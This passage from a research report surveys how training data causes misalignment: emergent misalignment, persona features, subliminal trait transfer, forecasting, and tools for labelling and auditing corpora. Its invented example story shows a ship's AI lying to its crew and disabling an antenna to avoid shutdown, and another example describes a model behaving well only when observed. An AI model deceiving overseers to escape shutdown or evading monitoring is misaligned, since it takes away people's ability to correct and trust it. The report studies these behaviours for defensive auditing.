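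Where misalignment appears after training on bad answers seems to depend more on the task than on the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on bad answers for one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. Topic labels would therefore be a poor guide to where misalignment appears, and an auditor would do better to record the task.

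The proportion of bad answers also matters. In mixed datasets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found misalignment when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but code answers had to be 75 percent insecure. A count of bad answers alone would not show whether a dataset had reached either level.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into features that each tend to be active on a particular kind of text. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Then they steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

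Of the ten features, the one OpenAI named "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on misalignment. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or fiction, including sarcastic bad advice and conflict in fan fiction. Some models' reasoning also suggests a change of character. In one example from OpenAI, a fine-tuned version of o3-mini describes its role as a "bad boy persona".

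These features show which kinds of text GPT-4o associates with its new behaviour, but they don't prove that such text caused it. Proving that would require training a second model without the text.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers a general explanation. Post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from the cast that a model has learned in pretraining, and refines it. Each training example serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, this works like Bayes' rule:

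P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

Suppose a model assigns a 5 percent probability to a malicious Assistant and 95 percent to a competent, honest one. If the malicious character would insert a flaw into the code half the time and the honest one only 1 percent of the time, one flawed answer raises the probability of malice to 72 percent (0.025 / 0.0345). If the user had asked for the flaw and both characters were equally likely to comply, the probability would stay at 5 percent. This would explain why inoculation prompting works. The numbers are invented, and real training changes a model much more gradually.

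If this account is right, labelling only AI characters is too narrow, because the relevant characters also include real people and fictional humans. Marks and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal representation of the Assistant was close to those of helpful human professionals. The findings of *Story Imprinting* about human characters who resemble an assistant also suggest that human characters matter. An auditor should therefore label every character's conduct and record separately whether the character is an AI.

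AI characters still deserve their own label. A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and some traits developers want, such as being comfortable with shutdown, are rare in non-AI characters.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about flipping a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. Although it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, it made the coin land on the preferred task 88 percent of the time and on the harmful one 1 percent of the time. The base model showed no such preference. Post-training evidently affected more than the Assistant's own lines, so labels for characters may not cover everything that matters.

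Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs also failed to protect against emergent misalignment, and none of the pretraining mixtures was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on well-behaved AI characters recommended "absolute censorship" to a hypothetical ruler of the world. Counting the portrayals of AI in the pretraining data would therefore have been little help in predicting how these models would respond to bad fine-tuning data.

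### Harmless facts that add up

A label for bad help can only flag text that has something wrong with it. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study, described an experiment to test whether a model could become misaligned when every training example was harmless. His team fine-tuned a GPT model on 90 biographical facts, given as answers to questions such as which soup or composer the speaker likes. Many people share any one of these tastes, but together they fit Adolf Hitler.

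The fine-tuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler. It also expressed his political views and talked about reclaiming territory for Germany, although the team had kept politics out of the training data. Similar experiments worked with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in web text.

No label for single documents could catch this, because the relevant information is in the combination of answers. Evans concedes that someone who read all 90 answers together might well recognise Hitler. They would have more trouble recognising an obscure figure.

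Political leanings can also spread beyond the subject of the training text. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics questions with factually defensible answers that leaned left or right. The model's positions on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste moved in the same direction after training on as few as 200 questions. Labels for stance on economic policy, like those of Ceron and colleagues, would probably reveal the slant in this dataset, but not its effect on other subjects. They would be less useful for another dataset Graham and colleagues tried, which expressed musical preferences such as a liking for country music.

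### Traits carried by numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, even a reader who sees the whole dataset finds nothing. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
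4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the system prompt.

The student often comes to prefer owls too. According to Evans, a preference for owls slightly alters the numbers a model produces, so a copy that learns to produce the same numbers partly recreates the preference. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

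The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they updated all of the student's weights (full fine-tuning), it named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time. When they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each weight matrix in just one direction, it did so 87 percent of the time. Adding more distinct sequences strengthened the transfer, but full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than a rank-2 adapter did.

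Ordinary prose can carry traits too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers passed to a student through a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary instruction data. Some cases are less mysterious than the numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday questions, and a filter removes answers that seem to reveal it. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often still find subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so a more careful labeller could catch some of this text.

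Auditors can identify some of this text only by recording where it came from. Askin and colleagues had misaligned teacher models answer harmless questions, removed every visibly misaligned answer and trained student models on the rest. The students gave misaligned answers 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model. When the teachers answered mathematics problems instead of everyday questions, the rate was 25.6 percent. In related tests, the teacher largely determined which tasks and subjects the misalignment affected, while the data determined how much of it passed on. Auditors could therefore spot a risk that isn't visible in the text if they knew which model wrote each document and how that model behaves. Developers can record this for their own synthetic data, but web pages rarely name the model that wrote them.

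### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All of these experiments used fine-tuning on small, uniform datasets. Every example in the insecure-code dataset came from the Assistant and had the same kind of flaw. A web corpus mixes good and bad advice from millions of writers. On the persona selection account, a stranger's bad advice on a forum adds to the characters the model can portray but isn't direct evidence about the Assistant, so the same text should have a weaker effect in pretraining. Hitler's tastes also usually appear on web pages that name him, rather than as one unnamed speaker's answers.

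Wang and colleagues' results for text written by people are somewhat reassuring, because they saw broad misalignment after fine-tuning on it only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Bad text can still affect a model when it makes up a small share of the training data. Activity in the toxic persona feature rose when only 5 percent of a dataset was bad, before any misalignment appeared in the answers. Evans's team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few seafood recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave normal advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Small amounts of bad text could have similarly narrow effects in pretraining, and general safety tests would probably miss them.

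Subliminal learning seems less likely to carry over fully to pretraining. It is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, whereas a new model begins pretraining from random weights. Transfer between different base models occurs but is usually weak. Pretraining also updates all the weights, which prevented transfer in the cat experiment at ordinary data sizes. However, a pretraining corpus may contain enough model-written text for transfer to occur anyway.

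Emergent misalignment is not just a by-product of training with adapters. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show an unsafe persona inside and outside the subject they were trained on. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates followed roughly the same straight line across five models. In the model where the researchers compared adapters with full fine-tuning, both methods produced lines with similar slopes.

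Askin and colleagues varied pretraining itself, but only in an artificial language where each task had two valid answers, one of which they called "misaligned". They raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent, trained the model to give the other answer, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one subject. For the hardest task, misalignment in other subjects rose from about 7 to 15 percent as the pretraining share increased. For the easiest task, the share made little difference. The experiment suggests that pretraining can affect how far later misalignment spreads, but it is weak evidence about real web text because the model was tiny and neither answer was harmful.

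The evidence at this stage is stronger for portrayals of AI, since Tice and colleagues changed them in pretraining data and measured the result. An auditor with a limited budget has good reason to label these portrayals first.

### Audits without a fixed list

Auditors can also look for patterns that nobody has listed. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a fine-tuning dataset and describe whatever might corrupt a model trained on it. They then used the description to predict the outcome before training.

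The auditor is GPT-5, with tools for searching and sampling a dataset of 1,000 examples. It reads about 100 to 200 of them and writes a short report on the harmful patterns it finds and how common they are. A second prompt scores how consistently these patterns push towards a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A simple statistical model, logistic regression, turns four numbers into a probability:

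- the score for the failure in question
- the dataset's highest score for any failure
- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning experiments
- how often the target model already showed it before fine-tuning

To test the forecasts, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on a selection of 32 datasets and measured 16 failures with multiple-choice questions. A failure counted only if it increased significantly and by more than harmless fine-tuning would explain. The final test had 426 cases, all with models and datasets the forecaster hadn't learned from.

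The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a random case where the failure increased than to a random one where it didn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method with GPT-5 as auditor | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Best model asked directly | 0.653 |
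| Target model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The leading models did poorly when asked directly, so most of the improvement seems to come from examining the dataset carefully and combining the results with past outcomes. The full method's probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.173 for predicting the overall rate of 22 percent in every case. On a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, the method was right 69.7 percent of the time, which makes it useful as a warning but much too unreliable for approving a dataset.

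Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or the type of failure, which also supports auditing in general.

The test may overstate how well the method works, however. For the ten datasets that target specific failures, the team kept only examples in which GPT-5 could identify the failure, and GPT-5 was also the auditor. None of the 32 datasets contained number sequences or harmless facts that together describe a particular person, so the method's performance on those cases is unknown. Although the auditor can describe any pattern, the forecasts cover only the 16 listed failures.

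Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. This usually reduced misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

The method has not yet been tested on pretraining data, where scale would be a major obstacle. The auditor reads 10 to 20 percent of its small datasets, which for C4 would mean 36 to 73 million documents. A random sample of 200 would almost certainly miss the rarest kinds of text, so an auditor would first need labels to narrow the corpus to a small part worth reading.

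## Four documents under each labelling scheme

The published figures for these schemes come from different text, so readers can't compare them directly. Applying every scheme to the same four documents gives a simpler comparison. The documents are invented, and each has at least five sentences because C4 drops anything shorter.

The story is a short version of the one about the ship's computer:

> The ship's AI wished the crew good morning and asked how they had slept. It was sorry to report that the long-range antenna had failed overnight. It said that going outside to repair the antenna would be too dangerous, and offered them tea. Nothing was wrong with the antenna. The AI had switched it off because Earth was about to send an order to shut the AI down. The crew thanked it and went to breakfast.

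The research post discusses a possible failure without taking sides:

> An LLM might behave well only when it expects someone to check its work. One way to test this is to give the model the same task twice, mentioning only in the first prompt that engineers will read the answer. If the model cheats more often on the second prompt, it may be responding to whether it is being observed, but the difference could also come from the change in wording.

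The chat log is headed "My chat with Juniper, an AI assistant", and each speaker's name is on its own line. Dana has "savings goals" of £1,200 to reach in ten months. Juniper suggests saving £100 a month, and Dana points out that this comes to only £1,000. Juniper replies: "You're right, I made a mistake. You need to save £120 a month. I've corrected the plan. Please keep checking my sums."

The review spells out the swear word:

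> I hate this f---ing robot vacuum. It's evil. On Monday it ate my phone charger, and on Tuesday it fell down the steps. The bin holds about a teaspoon of dust. I want my money back.

Entries marked "rule" in the table follow from a word list or another explicit rule. Entries marked "expected" are what the category definitions suggest a trained classifier would record. Nobody has run the classifiers on these texts.

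| Scheme | Story | Research post | Chat log | Review | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's filters | kept | kept | kept without heading and names | deleted | rule |
| What's In My Big Data, personal data | no match | no match | no match | no match | rule |
| What's In My Big Data, toxicity lexicon | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged | flagged | rule |
| What's In My Big Data, toxicity classifier | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | expected |
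| Dolma's toxicity filters | kept | kept | kept | first sentence deleted | expected |
| Mendu and colleagues' five harms | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | expected |
| Maini and colleagues' safety score | 0 | 0 | 0 or 2 | 1 or more | expected |
| WebOrganizer, topic | Science & Technology | Science & Technology or Software Development | finance | the home | expected |
| WebOrganizer, format | Creative Writing | Academic Writing or Personal Blog | no clear match | user review | expected |
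| Essential-Web, first digit of subject | 8 (literature) | 0 (includes computing) | 3 (social sciences) | 6 (technology) | expected |
| AI blocklist | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | rule |
| Political stance | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | expected |
| Narrative ratings | some cognition, little open conflict | low on agency | mild conflict | high emotion, some conflict | expected |

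### Why the schemes give these results

Most of the toxicity detectors flag only the review, the document that matters least for alignment. A vacuum cleaner that falls down the stairs doesn't show a disposition that a developer would worry about. The story passes because the AI in it is courteous.

Under Mendu and colleagues' labels, the swearing probably wouldn't count, since the review doesn't promote any of their five harms, but all four documents would then be labelled alike. On Maini and colleagues' scale, casual financial advice scores 2 and mild swearing scores 1, so the chat log, the only document in which an AI accepts correction, could score worse than the review.

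The topic schemes scatter the documents. Essential-Web would probably give them four different first digits, and Wettig and colleagues' formats would separate the story from the research post even if both had the same topic. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found a similar scattering in real web text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They took a million pages from Dolma 3, spread evenly over WebOrganizer's 24 topics, and looked for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment in four open models. The top pages for features that respond to villains and domination were concentrated in a few topics, while those for features that respond to sarcasm and similar rhetoric were much more spread out. For some of these rhetorical features, no topic supplied more than 10 percent of the top pages, compared with about 4 percent per topic under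 an even spread.

The AI blocklist flags all four documents. "LLM" is enough to flag the research post. The other three match the paired rule, which requires a term for an intelligent entity and a negative term:

- the story has "AI" and "dangerous"
- the chat log has "AI" and "goals"
- the review has "robot" and "evil"

"Dangerous" describes a spacewalk, "goals" refers to Dana's savings, and "evil" is a joke about an appliance, so none of the three negative terms refers to an AI's misconduct. The blocklist therefore gives the same flag to a document in which an AI lies to avoid shutdown and one in which an AI admits a mistake. Because the matches depend on wording, the blocklist might miss the story altogether if its AI were called Marlow and the term "AI" never appeared.

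The political labels don't measure anything in these documents. The narrative ratings do differ between documents, but the review could score higher on conflict than the story. This is because the definition of conflict includes struggles with technology, and the ship's crew in the story never learns that it has an opponent.

None of the schemes records much about conduct. If the chat log instead ended with Juniper insisting that £100 a month was enough and telling Dana to stop checking, the rating for conflict might rise, but every other entry in the table would probably stay the same. Essential-Web's separate label for technical correctness might change, but only because this mistake is in arithmetic.

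### What kind of failure each one is

The lack of a category for what an AI does explains most of the table. The toxicity schemes, harm labels, personal-data search and political labels have nowhere to record this, so better classifiers wouldn't help. The narrative ratings also lack the category, but they come closer because they measure how much of a character's thinking the text shows.

WebOrganizer and Essential-Web would give the story labels that also fit a story about an honest ship's AI. The blocklist's immediate rule makes even fewer distinctions, since it treats every text that mentions an LLM as the same kind.

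Tice and colleagues aimed the blocklist's paired rule at narratives in which AI systems behave badly, which is close to the right category. But because the rule only matches pairs of words, it flags the chat log and the review by mistake, and it could miss a story about Marlow.

C4 and Dolma can also remove the evidence before an audit begins. C4 deletes the whole review, which matters little for alignment. Its effect on the chat log is more worrying, because its line filters remove the heading and the speakers' names. Juniper's apology survives, but nothing in the remaining text shows that a machine wrote it. Dolma could do something similar to the review by deleting its first sentence, leaving a complaint about an unnamed evil thing that eats phone chargers. The AI blocklist would probably not flag either shortened document.

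### Six missing fields

The failures suggest that an audit of alignment-relevant text would need six pieces of information. For each one, the table gives a reader's answers for the four documents and summarizes the evidence on whether it matters.

| Field | Story | Research post | Chat log | Review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do? | deceives its crew to avoid shutdown | might behave well only when watched | admits an error, accepts correction | cleans badly | strong |
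| Is the agent an AI? | yes | yes | yes | barely an agent | mixed |
| Is an AI the speaker? | only in reported speech | no | yes | no | suggestive |
| Does the text approve? | unclear | neutral | neutral | condemns | indirect |
| Is the text fiction? | yes | no | no | no | mixed |
| How does the episode end? | the lie succeeds | no episode | Juniper corrects the plan | unresolved | none |

Conduct has the best support. Tice and colleagues' two sets of synthetic documents differed mainly in what the AI chose to do, and they had opposite effects on the models. *Story Imprinting* provides further evidence from a different kind of text. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser takes offence at an insult and starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards the model never gave harmful advice when the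 user stayed polite, but it did so in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user, compared with 0.9 percent for a model trained only on harmless stories. An auditor should therefore record what provokes the conduct as well as the conduct itself.

The field also needs a value for conduct that a text discusses but doesn't show, as in the research post. Even a careful label for conduct would miss some relevant text. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the characters gave equally good help with spreadsheets, and only the narrator's descriptions of their body language suggested whether they enjoyed the work. A model trained on characters who seemed to enjoy it chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for neutral characters and 16 percent for characters who seemed to dislike it.

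The evidence is less clear on whether the agent has to be an AI. All the characters in those stories were human, and in preliminary tests the researchers found no significantly greater effect from stories about AIs. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. A search for AI terms would probably miss a document like that.

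A character's resemblance to an assistant seems to matter more. In a further experiment, helpful and dismissive characters responded to the same cue with different habits, such as talking about bees or about crows. The fine-tuned model adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 percent. If this holds for lying, a polite liar like the ship's AI may influence a model more than a rude one would, yet a toxicity detector would flag only the rude one. The researchers found much weaker effects when they mixed similar stories into ordinary pretraining text, so the effect's size in a real corpus is uncertain.

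Tice and colleagues report one result that weakly supports a field for the agent's identity. Training on stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name lowered misaligned choices when the prompt told the model that it was that being. The support is weak because the model's corpus had also been filtered with the blocklist, which lowers misaligned choices by itself, while the comparison model was trained on unfiltered text.

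The chat log is the only one of the four documents in which an AI is the speaker. Šekrst found that the stock phrases of AI assistants are rare in pretraining text and common in post-training dialogues. After training on such dialogues, a version of OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in 31 percent of its answers, up from 2 percent. Without the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, the rate was 7 percent. A log pasted into a web page lacks that formatting, so it could have a weaker effect than the dialogues on how a model presents itself.

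Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written pages about villains and domination, presenting each page as the answer to a user's request. This didn't reliably cause broad misalignment. The most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time, and 32 percent of its answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new requests and answers based on the same pages, one model fine-tuned on them, Gemma 3 27B, gave 10.4 percent misaligned answers and under 10 percent incoherent ones. Similar pairs based on random pages led to 4.0 percent misaligned answers in the same model, so the content mattered too. Both the original pages and the rewritten answers were in the assistant's turn, so the speaker's position can't explain the difference between their results. An auditor may need to record whether a passage reads like an assistant's reply, as well as whether someone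 attributes it to an AI.

Nobody has tested whether a text's approval of an AI's conduct changes what a model learns from it. The nearest evidence comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which reports on models fine-tuned on documents containing invented facts. Adding a clear notice that the documents were false weakened the models' belief only when the facts were egregious. By analogy, a disclaimer at the top of a chapter about a deceptive AI might have little effect. But learning that something is true differs from learning to act in a certain way, so this finding is only a reason to test the question directly.

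The same research suggests that fiction could have less influence than other text, because models that treated the false documents as role play appeared not to absorb the beliefs. But the stories in *Story Imprinting* did change behaviour, as did Anthropic's stories about principled AIs. Tice and colleagues' stories had much less effect than their other documents, but the stories also depicted different conduct from those documents. A fair test would present the same acts once as fiction and once as a factual report.

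Endings plausibly matter, but this hasn't been tested. If the crew found the switch and shut the AI down, the story would contain the same lie, but the lie would fail. A model might learn from one version that lying works and from the other that it doesn't. The stories in *Story Imprinting* are too short to have much of a plot, so they can't show whether endings matter. It should at least be possible to label endings. *StoryScope* (2026) distinguishes AI-written from human-written fiction by narrative features, including plot and events. It describes AI-written fiction as having more linear plots and more explicit themes, which might make its endings and judgements easier to label than those of human novelists.

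### How social scientists classify writing about AI

Social scientists have developed categories specifically for public discussion of AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. A program grouped words that occur in similar contexts, and the researchers named each group. They treat these groups as frames, meaning ways of making sense of a subject, and sort them into four kinds:

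- components of AI systems, such as chips and large language models
- contexts in which people use AI, such as surgery, science fiction films and vacuums
- changes over time, such as automation and growing humanlikeness
- social issues, such as bias, job replacement and existential risk

These frames would scatter the four documents much as the topic schemes do. The story would probably fall under science fiction or existential risk, the research post under large language models, the chat log under virtual assistants, and the review under vacuums. None of the frames concerns whether an AI is honest with its operators or accepts correction. The method also uses only the newspaper text within two sentences of an AI term, 84 words on average, so in a long article it could easily separate a lie from the passage that exposes it.

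The interviews add three debates that cut across the frames. One is about method, meaning whether people build AI from explicit rules or let it learn from data, and has little to do with conduct. Another is about morality, which here means whether society should slow down or speed up AI development. A text's stance towards the technology can differ from its stance towards what a particular AI does. An enthusiast for faster development could still condemn the lie told by the ship's AI.

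The debate about mind is more useful for an audit. Views range from treating AI as a tool to treating it as something like a coworker, and Anthis and colleagues give vacuums as an example of AI that people readily see as a tool. An auditor could use this distinction to decide whether a text presents a machine as an agent. The auditor would then exclude the robot vacuum from a count of AI conduct and include the ship's AI and Juniper.

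## Adding the missing labels with existing tools

An auditor can fill in most of the six missing fields, such as what an AI does and whether the text approves, with tools that other researchers have already released. The work has six steps:

1. Divide the corpus by its existing topic and format labels.
2. Use keywords to select documents that may be about AI systems.
3. Have a large language model label a sample for the missing fields.
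4. Train a small labeller to imitate the large model.
5. Run the small labeller over the corpus.
6. Store its answers beside each document without changing the text.

Johnson and colleagues followed nearly the same steps to measure narrative in Dolma, so their study shows how the procedure works in practice.

### The labels in Dolma 3

Dolma 3 is a convenient place to start because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has already divided its web pages by topic and quality. According to Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the pool behind the Olmo 3 models contains 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, 97 percent of which are web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Olmo team gave every web page one of WebOrganizer's 24 topics and a quality score, then split each topic into 20 equal tiers by quality, producing 480 subsets. Each subset's folder is named for its topic and tier, so an auditor can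 download only the pages about literature.

Each page's record also includes its web address, crawl date and number of exact duplicates. An auditor could use these to compare portrayals of AI from different years, or to count distinct stories separately from copies. Google's Gemma 3 models also tagged some documents from scientific PDFs by type, such as academic paper, news article or textbook.

Dolma 3's web pages have no format labels because the team sorted them only by topic. A story set on a spaceship and an article about spaceships may therefore share a folder. The auditor could add format labels with WebOrganizer's classifier. Johnson and colleagues did this for the original Dolma, labelling one passage per document. The auditor could also start from *Essential-Web v1.0*, which already has WebOrganizer's format labels, plus "Unclassified" for pages that fit none of them.

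The pool also differs somewhat from the Olmo 3 models' training data, because Ai2 later changed the balance of topics and gave more weight to pages with high quality scores. An auditor who wants to describe the training data should use the final mix, which Ai2 released separately.

### Choosing candidates and labelling a sample

An auditor could select candidates using the 128 terms for intelligent entities in the blocklist from Tice and colleagues. The auditor should drop the requirement that a negative term also appear, because it would exclude a story with no negative words in which an AI cheerfully accepts shutdown.

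Any list of terms will miss some documents, such as a story about a ship's computer that the author only calls Marlow. The sample should also include random documents that match no keyword. Johnson and colleagues took a similar precaution. They used a classifier to score how likely each passage was to be narrative, then drew 85 percent of their hand-labelled passages from the likely ones and 15 percent regardless of score.

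People have to label some documents before a large model labels the rest. Johnson and colleagues split their 400 hand-labelled passages in two, using one half to choose the large model and the other to test the small one. None of the three large models they compared was best on every dimension, and they chose Gemma 4 partly because it was cheap. They had too few pairs of events to split, so they used the same pairs for both purposes and acknowledge that the small model's test on those pairs isn't fully independent. An auditor of AI deception would probably also have too few examples to split.

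The large model's prompt could reuse the three questions from Ceron and colleagues, with a type of conduct in place of a policy. The model should also answer separately for each AI character and quote the sentence that best supports each answer. A person can then check a label by reading that sentence and the text around it.

The small labeller can fill in several fields at once. One of the two classifiers in NarraBERT gives a passage nine ratings in a single pass. Rare labels need extra examples, though. Only 35 percent of passages contained two events, so Johnson and colleagues trained the event classifier on a separate sample with more events. This gave them 61,000 pairs of events instead of 24,000 for the same labelling cost. An auditor could likewise train on a sample with many deceptive AIs. The labeller would tend to predict deception too often, so the auditor should set its threshold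 on a random sample of the corpus.

### Running the labeller with the Dolma toolkit

Soldaini and colleagues released the software they used to build Dolma, and an auditor can use it to apply new labels. For each filter, the user chooses three settings:

- the text unit, such as a document, paragraph or sentence
- the scoring method, such as a regular expression or a simple classifier
- the removal policy, such as deleting the unit or replacing it with a fixed string

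An auditor needs only the first two. The toolkit writes its scores to separate files keyed by document ID, and the text changes only if someone later applies a removal policy. Several teams can therefore label the same corpus without exchanging copies, and a developer who distrusts a label can ignore it. The toolkit can also repeat chosen files when it assembles a training set, so a developer could use conduct labels to increase the share of stories in which an AI accepts correction.

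Soldaini and colleagues timed the toolkit by running filters modelled on C4's, which took 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, Dolma's 11.5 terabytes would take about 1,400 processor-hours, or a little over seven hours on a machine with 192 processors.

A neural labeller would need far more computing than C4's simple rules. Essential-Web's labeller used about 90,000 GPU-hours on 24 trillion tokens. At the same rate, labelling the 8.14 trillion tokens of web text in the Dolma 3 pool would take about 30,000 GPU-hours. If the auditor used keywords to select a tenth of the text, labelling that portion would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, but the auditor would then have to estimate from a sample how many relevant documents the keywords missed.

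### The arithmetic of a rare label

Even an accurate detector loses precision when a category is rare, but a second detector can recover much of it. Suppose one document in 1,000 shows an AI deceiving its operators. The first detector finds 95 percent of these documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The second reads only the flagged documents, finds 90 percent of the deceptive ones among them, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for a corpus of a million documents.

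| Stage | Show deception | Don't show it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Flagged by both, if their errors are independent | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| Flagged by both, if the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 855 | 2,997 | 22% |

The second detector raises precision from 9 to 81 percent and lowers recall only from 95 to 85.5 percent. These figures assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The last row shows the result if the second detector wrongly accepts 30 percent of the first's false alarms instead of 2 percent.

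The two detectors are likely to make mistakes on the same documents because some documents are hard for any detector to classify. Both could easily misclassify a story in which the crew falsely accuses an honest computer of lying. If the detectors were trained on labels from the same large model, they would also tend to reproduce its mistakes. An auditor can reduce this problem by using labels from a different model for each detector, or by giving one detector the whole document and the other only the scenes with the AI. The auditor still has to measure the combined precision by reading a sample of the documents that both detectors flagged.

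Keywords have the same problem when used as a first filter. If they discard 90 percent of the corpus and lose no relevant documents, deception becomes ten times as common among the remaining documents. The first detector's precision would then be about 49 percent if it still wrongly flagged only 1 percent of irrelevant documents. That error rate would probably rise, because documents that mention AI are harder to tell apart than random web pages.

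Auditors who want only a total might hope to skip the second detector and correct the first one's count with a standard formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, the first detector flags 1.094 percent of documents, and the formula correctly gives 0.1 percent. But if the auditor took the false-positive rate to be 1.05 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.047 percent, less than half the true share. Estimating the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 40,000 hand-labelled documents. Checking a few hundred of the flagged documents and multiplying the flagged count by the fraction that were flagged correctly takes much less labelling, but it doesn't measure how many documents the detector missed.

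### Searching for exact words

An auditor can also start from something a model has said and look for related text in its training data, most simply by searching for the same words. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that covers five trillion tokens and can count a phrase's occurrences in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Infini-gram relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For example, "the robot told the crew" has five starting positions, in this order:

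1. crew
2. robot told the crew
3. the crew
4. the robot told the crew
5. told the crew

The two places where "the" occurs are next to each other in the list. The same is true of any phrase in any corpus, so the engine only has to find the first and last matching entries and count from one to the other. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

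Before running a list of keywords over a corpus, an auditor could use infini-gram to count each term and remove those, such as "agents", that would bring in too many irrelevant pages. Infini-gram's public service covers C4, The Pile, DCLM (the source of Tice and colleagues' web text) and an earlier version of Dolma, but its *API Endpoint* page doesn't list Dolma 3. An index takes seven bytes per token, so one for the whole Dolma 3 pool would need about 65 terabytes.

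The service can also search for two terms together, such as "robot" and "deceived". By default, they must occur within 100 tokens of each other, and users can raise this limit to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the count from a random subset of documents. The estimate can be zero even for a pair of common words, so a zero doesn't prove that a corpus contains no such text.

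A companion engine, *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, 2025), covers more recent text. Its compressed index takes up less than half as much space as the text. The hosted version, described in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, includes seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. Each query is a single case-sensitive string. The engine matches characters instead of tokens, so an auditor searching for "AI" needs to add a space after it to exclude longer words.

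### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace applies this kind of search to a model's whole answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works on models whose full training data is available:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain unusual words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, would leave at most 23.
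3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
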